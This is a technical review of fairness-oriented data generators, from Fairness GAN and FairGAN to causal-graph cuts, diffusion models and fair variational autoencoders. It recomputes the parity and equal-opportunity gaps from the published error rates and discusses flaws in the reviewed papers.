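*Fairness GAN* describes its auxiliary classifier differently in its prose and its equations. In the prose, the classifier predicts the outcome Y from the sensitive attribute A, and training makes it do so as poorly as possible. In the equations, it predicts A from Y and learns to do so well on real data, while only the generator is trained to work against it. The direction of prediction doesn't change the ideal result, because if Y carries no information about A, the reverse is also true. The equations are the better guide for implementing the method.

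A more serious problem is that F_S does not appear in the discriminator's objective, so the classifier that predicts A from the outcome learns only from real outcomes and never adapts to the generator. The adversaries of Edwards and Storkey or Madras and colleagues keep learning from the current codes, so the pressure on the encoder stops once the codes contain no information about A. In the Fairness GAN, the pressure on the generator continues even after the generated outcomes contain no information about A.

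In CelebA, for example, the error rates that Sattigeri and colleagues published imply that women make up about 81% of the test faces labelled attractive and about 42% of the others. If the training data have the same proportions, the classifier gives a generated woman a probability of 0.81 of being a woman when she is labelled attractive and 0.42 when she is not. The generator can therefore lower F_S by labelling fewer women attractive. For a generated man, the probabilities of being a man are 0.19 and 0.58, so labelling more men attractive also lowers F_S. Both changes would still lower F_S once the two groups had equal rates, and F_S alone would be lowest if every man were labelled attractive and no woman were. Only the realism terms counteract this. The final rates depend on the balance between those terms and F_S, so the objective does not guarantee demographic parity even in the generated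 data.

The description of the generator also has a gap. The noise passes through a linear layer and four upsampling blocks to become a 64 by 64 pixel image, and the requested group enters this branch through its normalisation layers. The same noise passes through two further layers to become the outcome, but Sattigeri and colleagues do not mention the group entering there. It would have to for the fairness term to matter, because an outcome that depended on the noise alone would already be independent of A.

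### The equality-of-opportunity version

For equality of opportunity, the team multiplies the fairness loss by the generated outcome. The generator then lowers

J_S + I_S − C_S + Ỹ · F_S,

where the multiplication applies to each generated example before averaging. With Ỹ coded as 0 or 1, the fairness loss acts only on examples with the favourable outcome. Sattigeri and colleagues took the idea from Beutel and colleagues, who trained their adversary only on people with Y = 1, and from Zhang and colleagues.

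The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Beutel and colleagues' adversary receives the representation Z, which varies among people with Y = 1 and may reveal their group. The Fairness GAN's classifier receives only the outcome, which is the same for every example with Ỹ = 1. A true positive rate also requires both a true label and a prediction, but the generator produces a single outcome, so the modified loss cannot measure a gap in true positive rates. If the multiplier works purely as a switch, the loss pushes women's favourable outcomes toward unfavourable ones and does not act on men's unfavourable outcomes. Only experiments can show whether a classifier trained on the generated data comes closer to equality of opportunity.

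Gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no variable, so the team treated Y as continuous, moved its two values to about −0.8 and 0.8, and added a little noise. Multiplying the fairness loss by −0.8 would reverse it for unfavourable outcomes instead of switching it off, so an implementation first has to convert Y back to a scale from 0 to 1. The published description omits this step.

### Four tests on real images

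For each dataset, Sattigeri and colleagues set aside part of the real data for testing and trained two GANs on the rest, one for each criterion. They then trained three classifiers: one on the original training data and one on the output of each GAN. All three made predictions for the same real test images.

In the CelebA experiment, the protected attribute was sex and the outcome was the label "Attractive". Sattigeri and colleagues acknowledged the label's shortcomings, but found no other label in the face datasets common in GAN research that recorded a human judgment of quality.

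**CelebA by skin tone.** The outcome was the same. The team classified one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities using the Fitzpatrick scale of six skin types, and applied the result to that person's other photographs. Types I to III counted as light and IV to VI as dark.

The soccer dataset covers players in European professional leagues. The favourable outcome was receiving at most 0.12 yellow and red cards per match, and the protected attribute A was skin tone as rated by two annotators. Only 1,501 usable photographs remained after face detection, so the team added CelebA faces when training the two outputs that do not need an outcome label, which predict whether an image is real and which group it shows. The photographs could offer little help in predicting the outcome, because referees do not base their decisions on profile pictures.

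**Sketches.** Quick, Draw! is Google's collection of 50 million drawings. The team used its drawings of power outlets from Great Britain and Canada, with country as the protected attribute A. The favourable outcome was that the system, apparently automated, recognised the drawing. British outlets look different from Canadian ones, and British drawings were recognised less often.

### Recomputing the parity gap

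Sattigeri and colleagues report "demographic parity" for every classifier, but they define it as the difference between the groups' error rates rather than their approval rates. If a bank wrongly approves 20 of 100 applicants in one group and wrongly refuses 20 of 100 in the other, the error rates are equal, but the mistakes raise the first group's approval rate and lower the second's.

The published rates contain enough information to calculate the real parity gap. Let b be a group's base rate. The group's error rate combines two kinds of mistake:

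error rate = b × false negative rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

Solving for b gives

b = (false positive rate − error rate) / (false positive rate − false negative rate).

For women in CelebA, the classifier trained on original photographs had a false positive rate of 0.4043, a false negative rate of 0.1213 and an error rate of 0.2196, so b = 0.1847 / 0.2830, or about 0.65. For men, the same calculation gives 0.0822 / 0.3295, or about 0.25. The other two classifiers' rates give the same values because all three used the same test images.

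The share of a group that receives the favourable prediction is

b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

For women this is 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.40, or about 0.71, and for men 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75 × 0.09, or about 0.21. The parity gap is therefore 50 percentage points, while the published "demographic parity" is 4.5 points.

| Classifier's training data | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predicted attractive |
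|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Women | 87.9% | 40.4% | 71.4% |
| Original photographs | Men | 57.8% | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Parity version | Women | 81.8% | 51.9% | 71.4% |
| Parity version | Men | 59.3% | 23.6% | 32.5% |
| Opportunity version | Women | 78.8% | 42.3% | 66.1% |
| Opportunity version | Men | 56.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |

The parity version reduced the gap from 50 points to 39, and the opportunity version reduced it to 40. The labels themselves differ by 40 points between women and men, so the Fairness GAN removed roughly what the classifier trained on the original photographs had added. Overall error rose from 20% to 29% with the parity version and 27% with the opportunity version. By comparison, a rule that called every woman attractive and no man attractive would be wrong about 31% of the time.

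The table also shows that the parity gap fell because the parity version's classifier calls more men attractive. Nearly all of the additional men are false positives. The classifier calls the same share of women attractive as before, but false positives replace some of the correct predictions. Sattigeri and colleagues interpreted women's higher false positive rate as more favourable outcomes for women, but as many women lost a correct favourable prediction as gained a mistaken one.

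Both versions improved equality of opportunity by the same amount, narrowing the gap in true positive rates from 30.1 points to 22.5. (The published starting gap is 29.1 points, but the false negative rates beside it, 42.2% and 12.1%, differ by 30.1.) The version designed for equality of opportunity thus had no advantage on its own criterion. It also narrowed the gap entirely by lowering the true positive rate for women, since the rate for men fell slightly too. Zhang and colleagues' adversary narrowed the gap on Adult in much the same way.

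### Results on all four datasets

The same calculation works for the other datasets. The gaps here are in percentage points. Both kinds of gap are calculated from the published error rates instead of the published summary figures, several of which do not match those rates.

| Dataset | Classifier's training data | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, sex | Original | 50 | 30.1 | 20.2% |
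| | Parity version | 39 | 22.5 | 29.1% |
| | Opportunity version | 40 | 22.5 | 26.6% |
| CelebA, skin tone | Original | 21 | 11.8 | 19.5% |
| | Parity version | 19 | 10.9 | 33.9% |
| | Opportunity version | 15 | 8.5 | 32.4% |
| Soccer | Original | 3 | 1.1 | 46.0% |
| | Parity version | 20 | 19.5 | 51.2% |
| | Opportunity version | 6 | 1.6 | 50.6% |
| Sketches | Original | 13 | 5.3 | 8.6% |
| | Parity version | 11 | 6.1 | 19.4% |
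| | Opportunity version | 9 | 2.4 | 8.9% |

On CelebA by skin tone, the original data had a demographic parity gap of 21 points in favour of light-skinned people, but Sattigeri and colleagues concluded that it had "excellent demographic parity" because the error rates were almost equal. The parity version barely changed the gap and raised error by more than 14 points. The opportunity version did better on both criteria, but true positive rates again fell in both groups, from 69% to 63% for dark-skinned people and from 81% to 72% for light-skinned people.

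The soccer experiment failed. By the team's measure, parity improved "quite a lot", from 10.7 points to 6.3, but by the standard definition, the parity version increased the gap from 3 points to 20. It predicted a low card rate for 33% of light-skinned players and only 13% of dark-skinned ones, although dark-skinned players actually had low card rates more often (56% against 44%). Both versions were wrong more than half the time, making them less accurate than random guessing. The published rates also imply that the test set contained only about 50 dark-skinned players with Y = 1, so one player changes that group's true positive rate by two points.

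The sketches produced the clearest success and another failure. The opportunity version more than halved the gap in true positive rates between the two countries, raising the rate from 93% to 97% for British drawings and from 98% to 99% for Canadian ones. The classifier also became more lenient, accepting 42% of the unrecognisable British drawings instead of 26%, and 49% of the Canadian ones instead of 37%. This hardly raised overall error because about 84% of all the drawings have the favourable label.

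The parity version raised error on the sketches to 19.4% and slightly widened the gap in true positive rates. Accepting every drawing would have been wrong about 16% of the time, with no gap of either kind. Sattigeri and colleagues suspect that better parity would have required distorting individual images more than the discriminator allows. This is possible, but the discriminator only checks whether images look real. A generated drawing has no original to compare it with, so the GAN cannot measure how much it has distorted anyone's drawing.

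### The averaged faces

To see what the GANs had changed, the team computed the average generated image for each combination of group and outcome, along with the main variations around it. With the parity version, the average male face had fuller lips, larger eyes and a less defined jaw, whether or not the outcome was "attractive". The opportunity version changed the faces of men labelled unattractive much less, which fits a loss that acts only on favourable outcomes.

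In the skin-tone experiment, both versions made the two groups' average skin tones more alike. With the opportunity version, the average attractive face in the "dark" group appeared slightly lighter than the one in the "light" group. In the sketch experiment, recognised British drawings had typically shown a single socket with three holes, and Canadian ones a double socket with slots for flat blades. After training, each country's average drawing had some features of the other's.

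Sattigeri and colleagues present this kind of inspection as an advantage over representations, and it did reveal, as the error rates could not, that the generators altered what the groups look like as well as which outcomes they receive. This is troubling in a dataset meant for release. A classifier trained on lightened faces has fewer examples of dark skin to learn from, which may be one reason its error among real dark-skinned people rose from 18% to more than 31%. However, averages cannot show how varied the generated faces are, or whether the generator left out faces of ambiguous sex. Counting how often each generated group receives Ỹ = 1 would check the outcomes directly, but the published results do not include this count.

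### How much the fairness loss contributed

Less accurate classifiers often have smaller gaps, so the improvements need a baseline. One baseline is the classifier trained on original photographs, with a random share of its predictions replaced by coin flips. Replacing a quarter of the predictions shrinks every gap by a quarter. On CelebA by sex, this would give a parity gap of 38 points, a true-positive gap of 23 points and an error rate of 27.7%. The parity and opportunity versions both had about the same gaps as this baseline, with error rates of 29.1% and 26.6%. On skin tone, replacing 28% of the predictions would match both of the opportunity version's gaps with an error rate of 28%, while the opportunity version's error rate was 32.4%. The opportunity version did much better than coin flips only on the sketches, where matching its true-positive gap with coin flips would have meant an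 error rate of about 31%.

The experiments also lack a classifier trained on images from an ordinary GAN, so they cannot separate the effect of the fairness loss from the effect of replacing real photographs with artificial ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on CelebA in *Fair Attribute Classification Through Latent Space De-Biasing*. Adding unmodified GAN images to the real training data made their classifiers less fair than training on the real data alone. Fairness improved only when they also added altered copies, in which a face's apparent gender changed but the target label stayed the same. On their validation images, the average gap in true positive rates was 19.7 points without the altered copies and 16.1 with them. If the same holds for the Fairness GAN, its fairness loss had to offset the unfairness introduced by generated images before producing any net gain,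 and the coin-flip comparison may understate its effect.

Sattigeri and colleagues compared their method with no other because, they said, no earlier way of repairing a dataset could handle images. But the methods of Hardt, Beutel, Zhang and their colleagues address the same gaps at other stages and could have served as a reference. Each dataset also had only one training/test split and one GAN per criterion. The published rates are averages over "iterations of the classifier", with no measure of spread, so they do not show how much the results would change with a newly trained GAN. On CelebA, where the test set has about 20,000 images, the instability of adversarial training is a bigger concern than sampling error. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiments offer no evidence about distribution shift beyond the step from artificial faces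 to real ones.

The journal version of *Fairness GAN* appeared in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 2019. No independent replication seems to have followed. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare their own method with the Fairness GAN on the "Attractive" task, but their figures for it appear to be rounded from the original paper, with some errors. For example, they list the parity version's overall error as 22%, but the original figure is 29%. For their own classifier, trained only on artificial images, they report an overall error of 20% and a gap of 21 points in false negative rates. That suggests a classifier can learn from artificial faces without losing as much accuracy as it does with the Fairness GAN, though some of the rates in their comparison are inconsistent with each other. Their approach uses a single GAN for all of CelebA's labels, while the Fairness GAN needs a new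 one for each combination of outcome, sensitive attribute and criterion.

A different approach is to edit each real photograph. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, point out that the Fairness GAN cannot produce a fair version of a given person's image, because its output does not correspond to anyone in the original data. Their network, which has no adversary, changes a photograph as little as possible while keeping it useful for predicting Y. It minimises a statistical measure of the dependence between the edited image and A among people with Y = 1, and maximises the same measure for the part that the edit removes, so that the removed part carries the information about A.

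On CelebA, again with sex and "Attractive", Quadrianto and colleagues' best setting reduced the gap in true positive rates from 33.8 points to 18.7, while accuracy fell from 80.6% to 80.2%. The rate for men rose from 57.0% to 65.6%, and the rate for women fell from 90.8% to 84.3%. This is a larger reduction than the Fairness GAN achieved, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The two results are not directly comparable, because Quadrianto and colleagues used a different classifier, different test images and several settings, and their classifier predicts from edited photographs.

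Their edits resemble the Fairness GAN's feminised faces. The network mostly coloured the lips and altered the area around the eyes. In a second experiment, they edited CelebA's labels instead of the pixels, and the predictions for 647 men changed from a wrong "not attractive" to a correct "attractive". The network had added heavy makeup to the labels of 641 of these men and lipstick to those of 639.

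Sattigeri and colleagues left equalized odds for future work. In *Conditionally Independent Data Generation* (2021), Ahuja, Sattigeri and colleagues presented a GAN that can target it. Its extra discriminators measure whether the outcome still depends on A among people with the same true label. Unlike the Fairness GAN's opportunity loss, this design keeps the true label and the generated prediction separate. They tested it on the Adult dataset, not on images.

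## Other generators of fair data, from FairGAN to diffusion models

### FairGAN

The classifier that enforces fairness in the Fairness GAN receives only outcomes, and it never adapts to the generator. FairGAN, which Xu and colleagues designed for tables instead of images, has neither limitation. Its generator takes a group a and random noise, and produces a row of features x̂ with an outcome ŷ. One discriminator, D₁, learns to tell real rows from generated ones. A second, D₂, receives only generated rows, without the group, and learns to predict which group each row belongs to. The objective is

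V = E[log D₁(x, y, a)] + E[log(1 − D₁(x̂, ŷ, a))] + λ · (E₁[log D₂(x̂, ŷ)] + E₀[log(1 − D₂(x̂, ŷ))]),

where E₁ and E₀ are averages over the generated rows of groups 1 and 0. Training adjusts the discriminators to raise V and the generator to lower it.

With the best possible discriminators, the generator's loss is, apart from a constant,

2 · JSD(real rows, generated rows) + 2λ · JSD(generated group 1, generated group 0).

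JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. If the groups differ in the real data, no generator can make both terms zero, so λ sets a compromise between realism and fairness.

Xu and colleagues tested FairGAN on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute A and λ = 1. They compared it with an ordinary GAN and with a naive baseline that generates rows without A and assigns each row a sex at random. The classifiers here are linear, do not use A as an input, and are tested on real data. Gaps are in percentage points.

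| Training data | Parity gap in the data | Parity gap of the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6% |
| Sex assigned at random | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

The naive method produces data with almost perfect demographic parity, but a classifier trained on that data is nearly as unfair as one trained on real data. Random assignment breaks the link between the outcome and the recorded sex but doesn't change the features, which reveal sex in real people. FairGAN's second discriminator receives the features as well as the outcome, so the generator has to change both.

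FairGAN only partly removes information about sex from the features it generates. A linear classifier that predicted sex from those features had an average error rate of 38.6% across the two groups, compared with 15.4% on the real data and 50% for guessing. By the argument behind LAFTR, this error rate means that some classifier on the generated features has a parity gap of 100 − 2 × 38.6, or about 23 percentage points.

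Xu and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on features with no link to A would also be fair to real people, but their own toy example suggests otherwise. Its single feature is centred on 1 in one group and on 3 in the other, and FairGAN generates both groups with similar averages. Suppose that this average is about 2, and that a favourable outcome becomes more likely as the feature rises. A classifier trained on the generated data might then put its cut-off near 2. It would accept more than 90% of real people in one group and reject more than 90% in the other.

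### FairGAN+ and equality of opportunity

A year later, Xu and colleagues acknowledged in *FairGAN+* (2019) that fair data cannot guarantee a fair classifier, especially when fairness means equality of opportunity. As in the Fairness GAN, the generated data contain no predictions, so the generator cannot control true positive rates. Even if features and outcomes are independent of sex in the generated data, real high-earning women may work in different occupations from real high-earning men, and a classifier may recognise one group more easily than the other.

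FairGAN+ therefore trains a classifier alongside the generator and adds a third discriminator, D₃, which tries to predict A from the classifier's output. The inputs and training data of D₃ determine the fairness criterion, as they do for Zhang's adversary. Xu and colleagues tested the demographic-parity and equalized-odds versions on Adult, again with sex as A.

| Classifier | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Accuracy |
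|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 18.3 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 84.5% |
| Trained on FairGAN data | 9.0 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 82.6% |
| Zhang's adversary, real data | 7.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 79.0% |
| FairGAN+, parity version | 1.4 | not reported | not reported | 81.8% |
| FairGAN+, equalized-odds version | not reported | 3.1 | 2.5 | 82.2% |

Training on FairGAN's data halved the parity gap but did not improve equality of opportunity. The gap in true positive rates rose from 10.2 points to 14.7, though the rise may be chance because the gap varied widely between the five runs (a standard deviation of 6.1 points). FairGAN+ reduced this gap to 3.1 points.

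The 9.0-point parity gap is also about twice the 4.6 points in the earlier paper. The published statistics for the two sets of FairGAN data are identical, so the data were probably the same and only the type of classifier differed. This is a problem for a data owner who does not know what kind of classifier users will train.

Most of the gain from FairGAN+ seems to come from the adversary on the classifier's output, because Zhang's method, which uses such an adversary but generates no data, achieved similar gaps in error rates. Xu and colleagues attribute FairGAN+'s better accuracy to joint training. But Zhang and colleagues reported 84.5% accuracy on Adult with a 1.1-point gap in true positive rates, so the comparison probably used a poorly tuned version of Zhang's method. Like any adversary on a classifier's output, D₃ improves fairness only for the classifier it was trained with.

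### TabFairGAN

Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, replaced the second discriminator with a simple penalty. Their model is a Wasserstein GAN, in which a critic C gives each row a score instead of a probability of being real, an arrangement that makes training more stable. In the first phase, the generator learns only to produce realistic rows. In the second, its loss becomes

−E[C(x̂, ŷ, â)] + λ · (P(ŷ = 1 | â = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | â = 0)),

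where â is the generated group and group 1 is the advantaged one.

The penalty is the signed parity gap, so it falls below zero when the generator favours group 0 and keeps falling until everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1 has the favourable outcome. Using the gap's absolute value or square would have avoided this. Parity therefore depends on choosing λ and the length of the second phase well. Rajabi and Garibay set both separately for each dataset, with λ ranging from 0.5 to 2.5 and the second phase from 5 to 30 passes through the data.

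They tested the model on Adult and three other datasets: a Portuguese bank's marketing records, a survey of US law students, and records from COMPAS, a system that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. The favourable outcome on COMPAS was a low risk score. The classifiers are decision trees tested on real people's records. Each "±" is a standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset and A | Parity gap in real data | Parity gap in generated data | Parity gap of the classifier | Accuracy (trained on real data) |
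|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19.5 | 0.9 ± 2.7 | 8.2 ± 3.8 | 77.3% (81.6%) |
| Bank, age | 12.6 | 0.1 ± 1.1 | 6.0 ± 5.6 | 85.4% (87.9%) |
| COMPAS, race | 25.8 | 0.9 ± 10.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 | 86.0% (90.3%) |
| Law school, race | 30.2 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 15.3 ± 7.2 | 84.7% (85.4%) |

The generated data come close to parity on average, but the individual runs on COMPAS missed it by about 10 points in one direction or the other. Classifiers trained on the generated data are much less fair than the data. Rajabi and Garibay traced the problem on COMPAS to the column for each defendant's level of supervision, which has a 0.76 correlation with the risk score. The penalty acts directly only on the outcome and the group, so it does not require the generator to weaken such proxies. The paper gives no parity gaps for classifiers trained on the real data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement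 came from TabFairGAN.

### Editing faces inside a trained GAN

The methods so far build fairness into the generator's training. Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *Fair Attribute Classification Through Latent Space De-Biasing*, instead start from an ordinary GAN trained on CelebA and choose its inputs to make the generated data fairer. Each input is a latent vector z, a list of 512 random numbers, and similar vectors produce similar faces. To make an altered copy of a face, they look for a second vector z′ that reverses the apparent gender but keeps the target attribute, such as smiling.

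To find it, they generated 10,000 faces, labelled them with ordinary classifiers, and fitted two flat boundaries in the latent space, one for gender and one for the target. Each boundary gives a vector a score, which is positive on one side and negative on the other:

gender score = w_g · z + b_g, target score = w_t · z + b_t,

where w_g and w_t are directions of length 1. Moving along w_g changes the gender score, but if the two attributes are correlated in the training photographs, it changes the target score too. Let c = w_g · w_t measure how far the directions overlap. The direction

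d = w_g − c · w_t

removes the overlap. Since w_t · d = c − c = 0, moving along d leaves the target score unchanged. Since w_g · d = 1 − c², the step

z′ = z − 2 · (gender score) / (1 − c²) · d

reverses the gender score exactly. The length of this step is 2 × |gender score| / √(1 − c²), so it grows as the attributes become harder to separate. At c = 0.9 it is more than twice as long as at c = 0, and a long step may reach vectors from which the GAN produces poor faces.

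Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 pairs, each a generated face and its altered copy, to the 162,770 real training photographs. They trained one classifier for each of 26 attributes. For the 14 whose labels they judged consistent and independent of gender, such as smiling or wearing a hat, the average gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 16.7 points to 13.9. For attributes that annotators seemed to judge differently for men and women, including "Attractive", the gap fell from 25.7 to 23.4. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3.5 to 5 points either way, so both improvements are uncertain. Average precision, which measures accuracy across all cut-offs, fell by less than one point.

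Fitting a separate target boundary for each gender helped more with the second kind of attribute. On validation images, it reduced the gap from 21.4 points with a shared boundary to 17.2, with no loss of precision.

A much simpler method, which gives people with underrepresented combinations of traits more weight during training and uses no generated images, did better on equality of opportunity. Its average gap was 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the edited pairs and 23.9 for adversarial training. However, its average precision was about two points lower than that of the edited pairs, and it overcorrected, reversing some of the associations in the data. The edited pairs also worked poorly for attributes that occur mostly in one gender, with a gap of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that learns a separate classifier for each gender.

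### DECAF: cutting edges in a causal graph

A lender might accept that income affects loan decisions but not that race does, even though income and race are correlated. Unlike the methods above, van Breugel and colleagues' *DECAF* (2021) can make this distinction, because its generator follows a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each column of the table to the columns it influences. The user has to supply the graph or estimate it from data.

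Each column has its own small network, which receives only that column's direct causes, called its parents. Generating a row means working through the graph in order:

P(row) = P(column 1 | its parents) × P(column 2 | its parents) × …

Suppose the graph runs from race to postcode and from postcode to loan approval. The generator draws a race, then a postcode that is plausible for that race, then a decision based on the postcode. To remove the arrow from postcode to approval, the user gives the decision network a postcode drawn at random from the whole dataset instead of the applicant's own, without changing the trained networks. The decision then cannot depend on race through postcode.

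Van Breugel and colleagues turn three definitions of fairness into rules for choosing the cuts:

- Fairness through unawareness cuts only a direct arrow from A to the outcome.
- Demographic parity cuts every directed path from A to the outcome.
- Conditional fairness cuts every such path except those through columns that the user considers legitimate, such as qualifications.

Equality of opportunity is not on the list, and cutting edges from the graph cannot express it because the graph contains no predictions. *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF*, which built on the original team's incomplete code, found the results reproducible but difficult to interpret.

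### The same cuts in nine generators

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether the cuts work outside DECAF. They applied all three rules to nine generators in 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS, with several choices of sensitive attributes. The generators belong to three families. The first, causal GANs, includes DECAF itself. The second, causal diffusion models, has the same structure, but each column's network learns to remove noise from data instead of competing with a discriminator. The third, marginals-based generators, counts how often pairs of values occur together instead of training such networks, adds noise to the counts to protect privacy, and generates a table that matches the noisy counts. For this family, a cut means never counting a pair that would connect A to the outcome.

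Golob and colleagues trained a classifier on each generated dataset and measured its parity gap on real people's data, using the largest gap when there were several sensitive attributes. The table gives average gaps in percentage points and AUC as a percentage, where 50 is random guessing.

| Generators | Cut | Adult gap | Adult AUC | COMPAS gap | COMPAS AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | None | 21.0 | 79.4 | 23.4 | 66.2 |
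| | Conditional | 12.5 | 73.7 | 17.8 | 64.4 |
| | Parity | 10.3 | 64.0 | 16.8 | 62.6 |
| Causal GAN | None | 16.4 | 77.0 | 25.4 | 65.3 |
| | Conditional | 3.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| | Parity | 1.8 | 53.5 | 16.0 | 55.4 |
| Causal diffusion | None | 15.9 | 80.5 | 21.8 | 64.7 |
| | Conditional | 3.9 | 62.2 | 15.9 | 60.1 |
| | Parity | 2.5 | 49.3 | 13.7 | 51.5 |

The cuts reduced the average gap in every generator family, so the mechanism does not depend on GANs. Cutting only the direct arrow, which leaves the proxies in place, reduced the gap on Adult by at most 2 points.

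The smallest gaps on Adult, 1.8 and 2.5 points, came with AUCs of 53.5 and 49.3. Those classifiers barely predict income, and a classifier that has learned nothing useful is unlikely to favour either group. Golob and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by counting only cases in which the uncut generator gave an AUC above 60, but they set no minimum for AUC after the cut, when the predictions collapsed. They report that AUC fell by an average of 7 points with conditional cuts and 15 with parity cuts, but for causal diffusion on Adult, parity cuts lowered it by 31.

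Noise is a baseline here, as coin flips were for the Fairness GAN. Replacing a random share of a classifier's scores with scores drawn from the whole test population shrinks both the parity gap and the AUC's margin over 50 by that share, on average. On Adult, the conditional cuts did better than noise in all three families. With causal GANs, for instance, they left 22% of the gap and 41% of the margin. The parity cuts did no better than noise. They left 49% of the gap and 48% of the margin with marginals-based generators, and 16% of the gap and none of the margin with causal diffusion. On COMPAS, where the gaps are less certain, only the marginals-based generators beat noise with either kind of cut.

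One reason for the large loss of AUC is that the parity cuts on Adult remove almost nine arrows on average, so few informative columns still affect the outcome. Another is that random substitution gives a trained network combinations of values that were not in its training data. A marginals-based generator avoids this problem by leaving out the forbidden pairs before training. With conditional cuts, each removed link lowered its AUC by less than half as much as in the causal GANs and diffusion models, for about the same reduction in the gap.

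Golob and colleagues also compared cuts in one marginals-based generator with standard remedies applied after the data is released. On COMPAS, the strongest remedy, Hardt-style adjustment of the classifier's output for equalized odds, left a parity gap of 2.3 points, while the parity cuts left 14.8. On Adult, the cuts did better, leaving 0.6 points to the adjustment's 1.5. All of these classifiers were within about a point of the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. The argument for cuts is that they are built into the released data, while whoever trains a classifier can skip a later remedy.

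### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is trained to recover real examples from copies with varying amounts of noise added. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. It needs no discriminator, so it avoids the unstable adversarial training of GANs. This has made diffusion the usual starting point for new work on fair tabular data. In Golob and colleagues' tests on Adult, the average distance between real and generated pairs of columns, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 for causal diffusion and 0.60 for DECAF. The best marginals-based generator scored 0.05, better than both.

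*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) combines a diffusion model with an autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses each row into eight codes from a learned list of 1,024 and rebuilds the row from them. A discriminator judges the rebuilt rows, as in a GAN. The diffusion model then learns to refine the rebuilt rows, given A. Neither training stage has a fairness term. To generate data, the user draws A by a fair coin flip, decodes random codes into a rough row, and refines it in 50 steps.

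Drawing A evenly only ensures groups of equal size, not demographic parity, which Nagesh and colleagues claim it ensures "by construction". The groups in the bank example are already equal in size, but their repayment rates are 60% and 30%, and a faithful generator would keep that difference.

They also credit a technique called guidance with pulling the groups together. At each step, the model makes one prediction without A and another with A, and combines them:

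guided prediction = prediction without A + w · (prediction with A − prediction without A).

With w = 1, the setting in their experiments, this is the prediction with A. Larger values exaggerate what distinguishes each group, so they would tend to push the groups apart. Only values below 1, which the method does not use, would bring them closer. Nagesh and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical guarantee of fairness among their limitations.

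The measured results are still better than those for real data. They come from classifiers tested on real people in the Adult, bank marketing and COMPAS datasets. The parity ratio divides the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means perfect parity. The equalized-odds ratio does the same for true and false positive rates and takes the lower of the two results. Yang and colleagues published two competing methods in 2025, FairTGAN and FairTabDDPM, which are a GAN and a diffusion model with fairness penalties.

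| Training data | Parity ratio, Adult | Equalized-odds ratio, Adult | AUC, Adult | Parity ratio, average | Equalized-odds ratio, average | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.31 | 0.19 | not reported | 0.46 | 0.40 | not reported |
| FairTGAN | 0.55 | 0.70 | 88.1 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 81.6 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.54 | 0.16 | 89.3 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 85.2 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.53 | 0.59 | 82.6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 70.8 |

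FairDiffuseVQVAE has the best average fairness scores and the worst average AUC. On Adult, the GAN beats it on all three measures. FairDiffuseVQVAE's fairness advantage comes from the other two datasets, where its AUC is only 68.9 and 60.9, so lost information may again explain much of its fairness.

Nagesh and colleagues' main claim, an equalized-odds ratio twice that of FairTabDDPM, also relies on doubtful figures. Five of the six fairness ratios listed for FairTabDDPM match, to three decimal places, those listed for TabDDPM, a diffusion model with no fairness penalty. Either the penalty had no effect in those cases or someone copied the wrong numbers.

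The results also vary widely between training runs. On the bank data, the parity ratio averaged 0.69 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the real data. A data owner who trained the model once could easily release a table hardly fairer than the original.

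## Fair variational autoencoders

A fair VAE encodes real people's records instead of generating artificial ones, so the same encoder can process both the training data and each new applicant's record. This avoids the mismatch between artificial and real records, and restores the demographic-parity guarantee that an invariant representation provides. Most later models build on the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) of Louizos and colleagues.

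### Giving the group to the decoder

Louizos and colleagues removed the ordinary VAE's incentive to store A in the code by giving A to the decoder separately. Their simplest model assumes that a person's features arise in two steps. A code z comes from a standard Gaussian prior p(z), which is the same for every group, and the features x then come from p(x | z, a). The encoder, q(z | x, a), works backwards from the features to the code. Training maximises the right-hand side of

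log p(x | a) ≥ E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)).

The KL term penalises all information in the code, including information about A, which the decoder already has. Encoding A therefore increases the penalty without improving reconstruction.

Mutual information makes this argument exact. I(Z; A) measures how much Z reveals about A, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Two inequalities from *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* apply here:

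- average KL term ≥ I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)
- average reconstruction term ≤ I(Z; X | A) − H(X | A)

I(Z; X | A) is what the code reveals about the features of someone whose group is already known, and H(X | A) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of those features. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

average lower bound ≤ −H(X | A) − I(Z; A).

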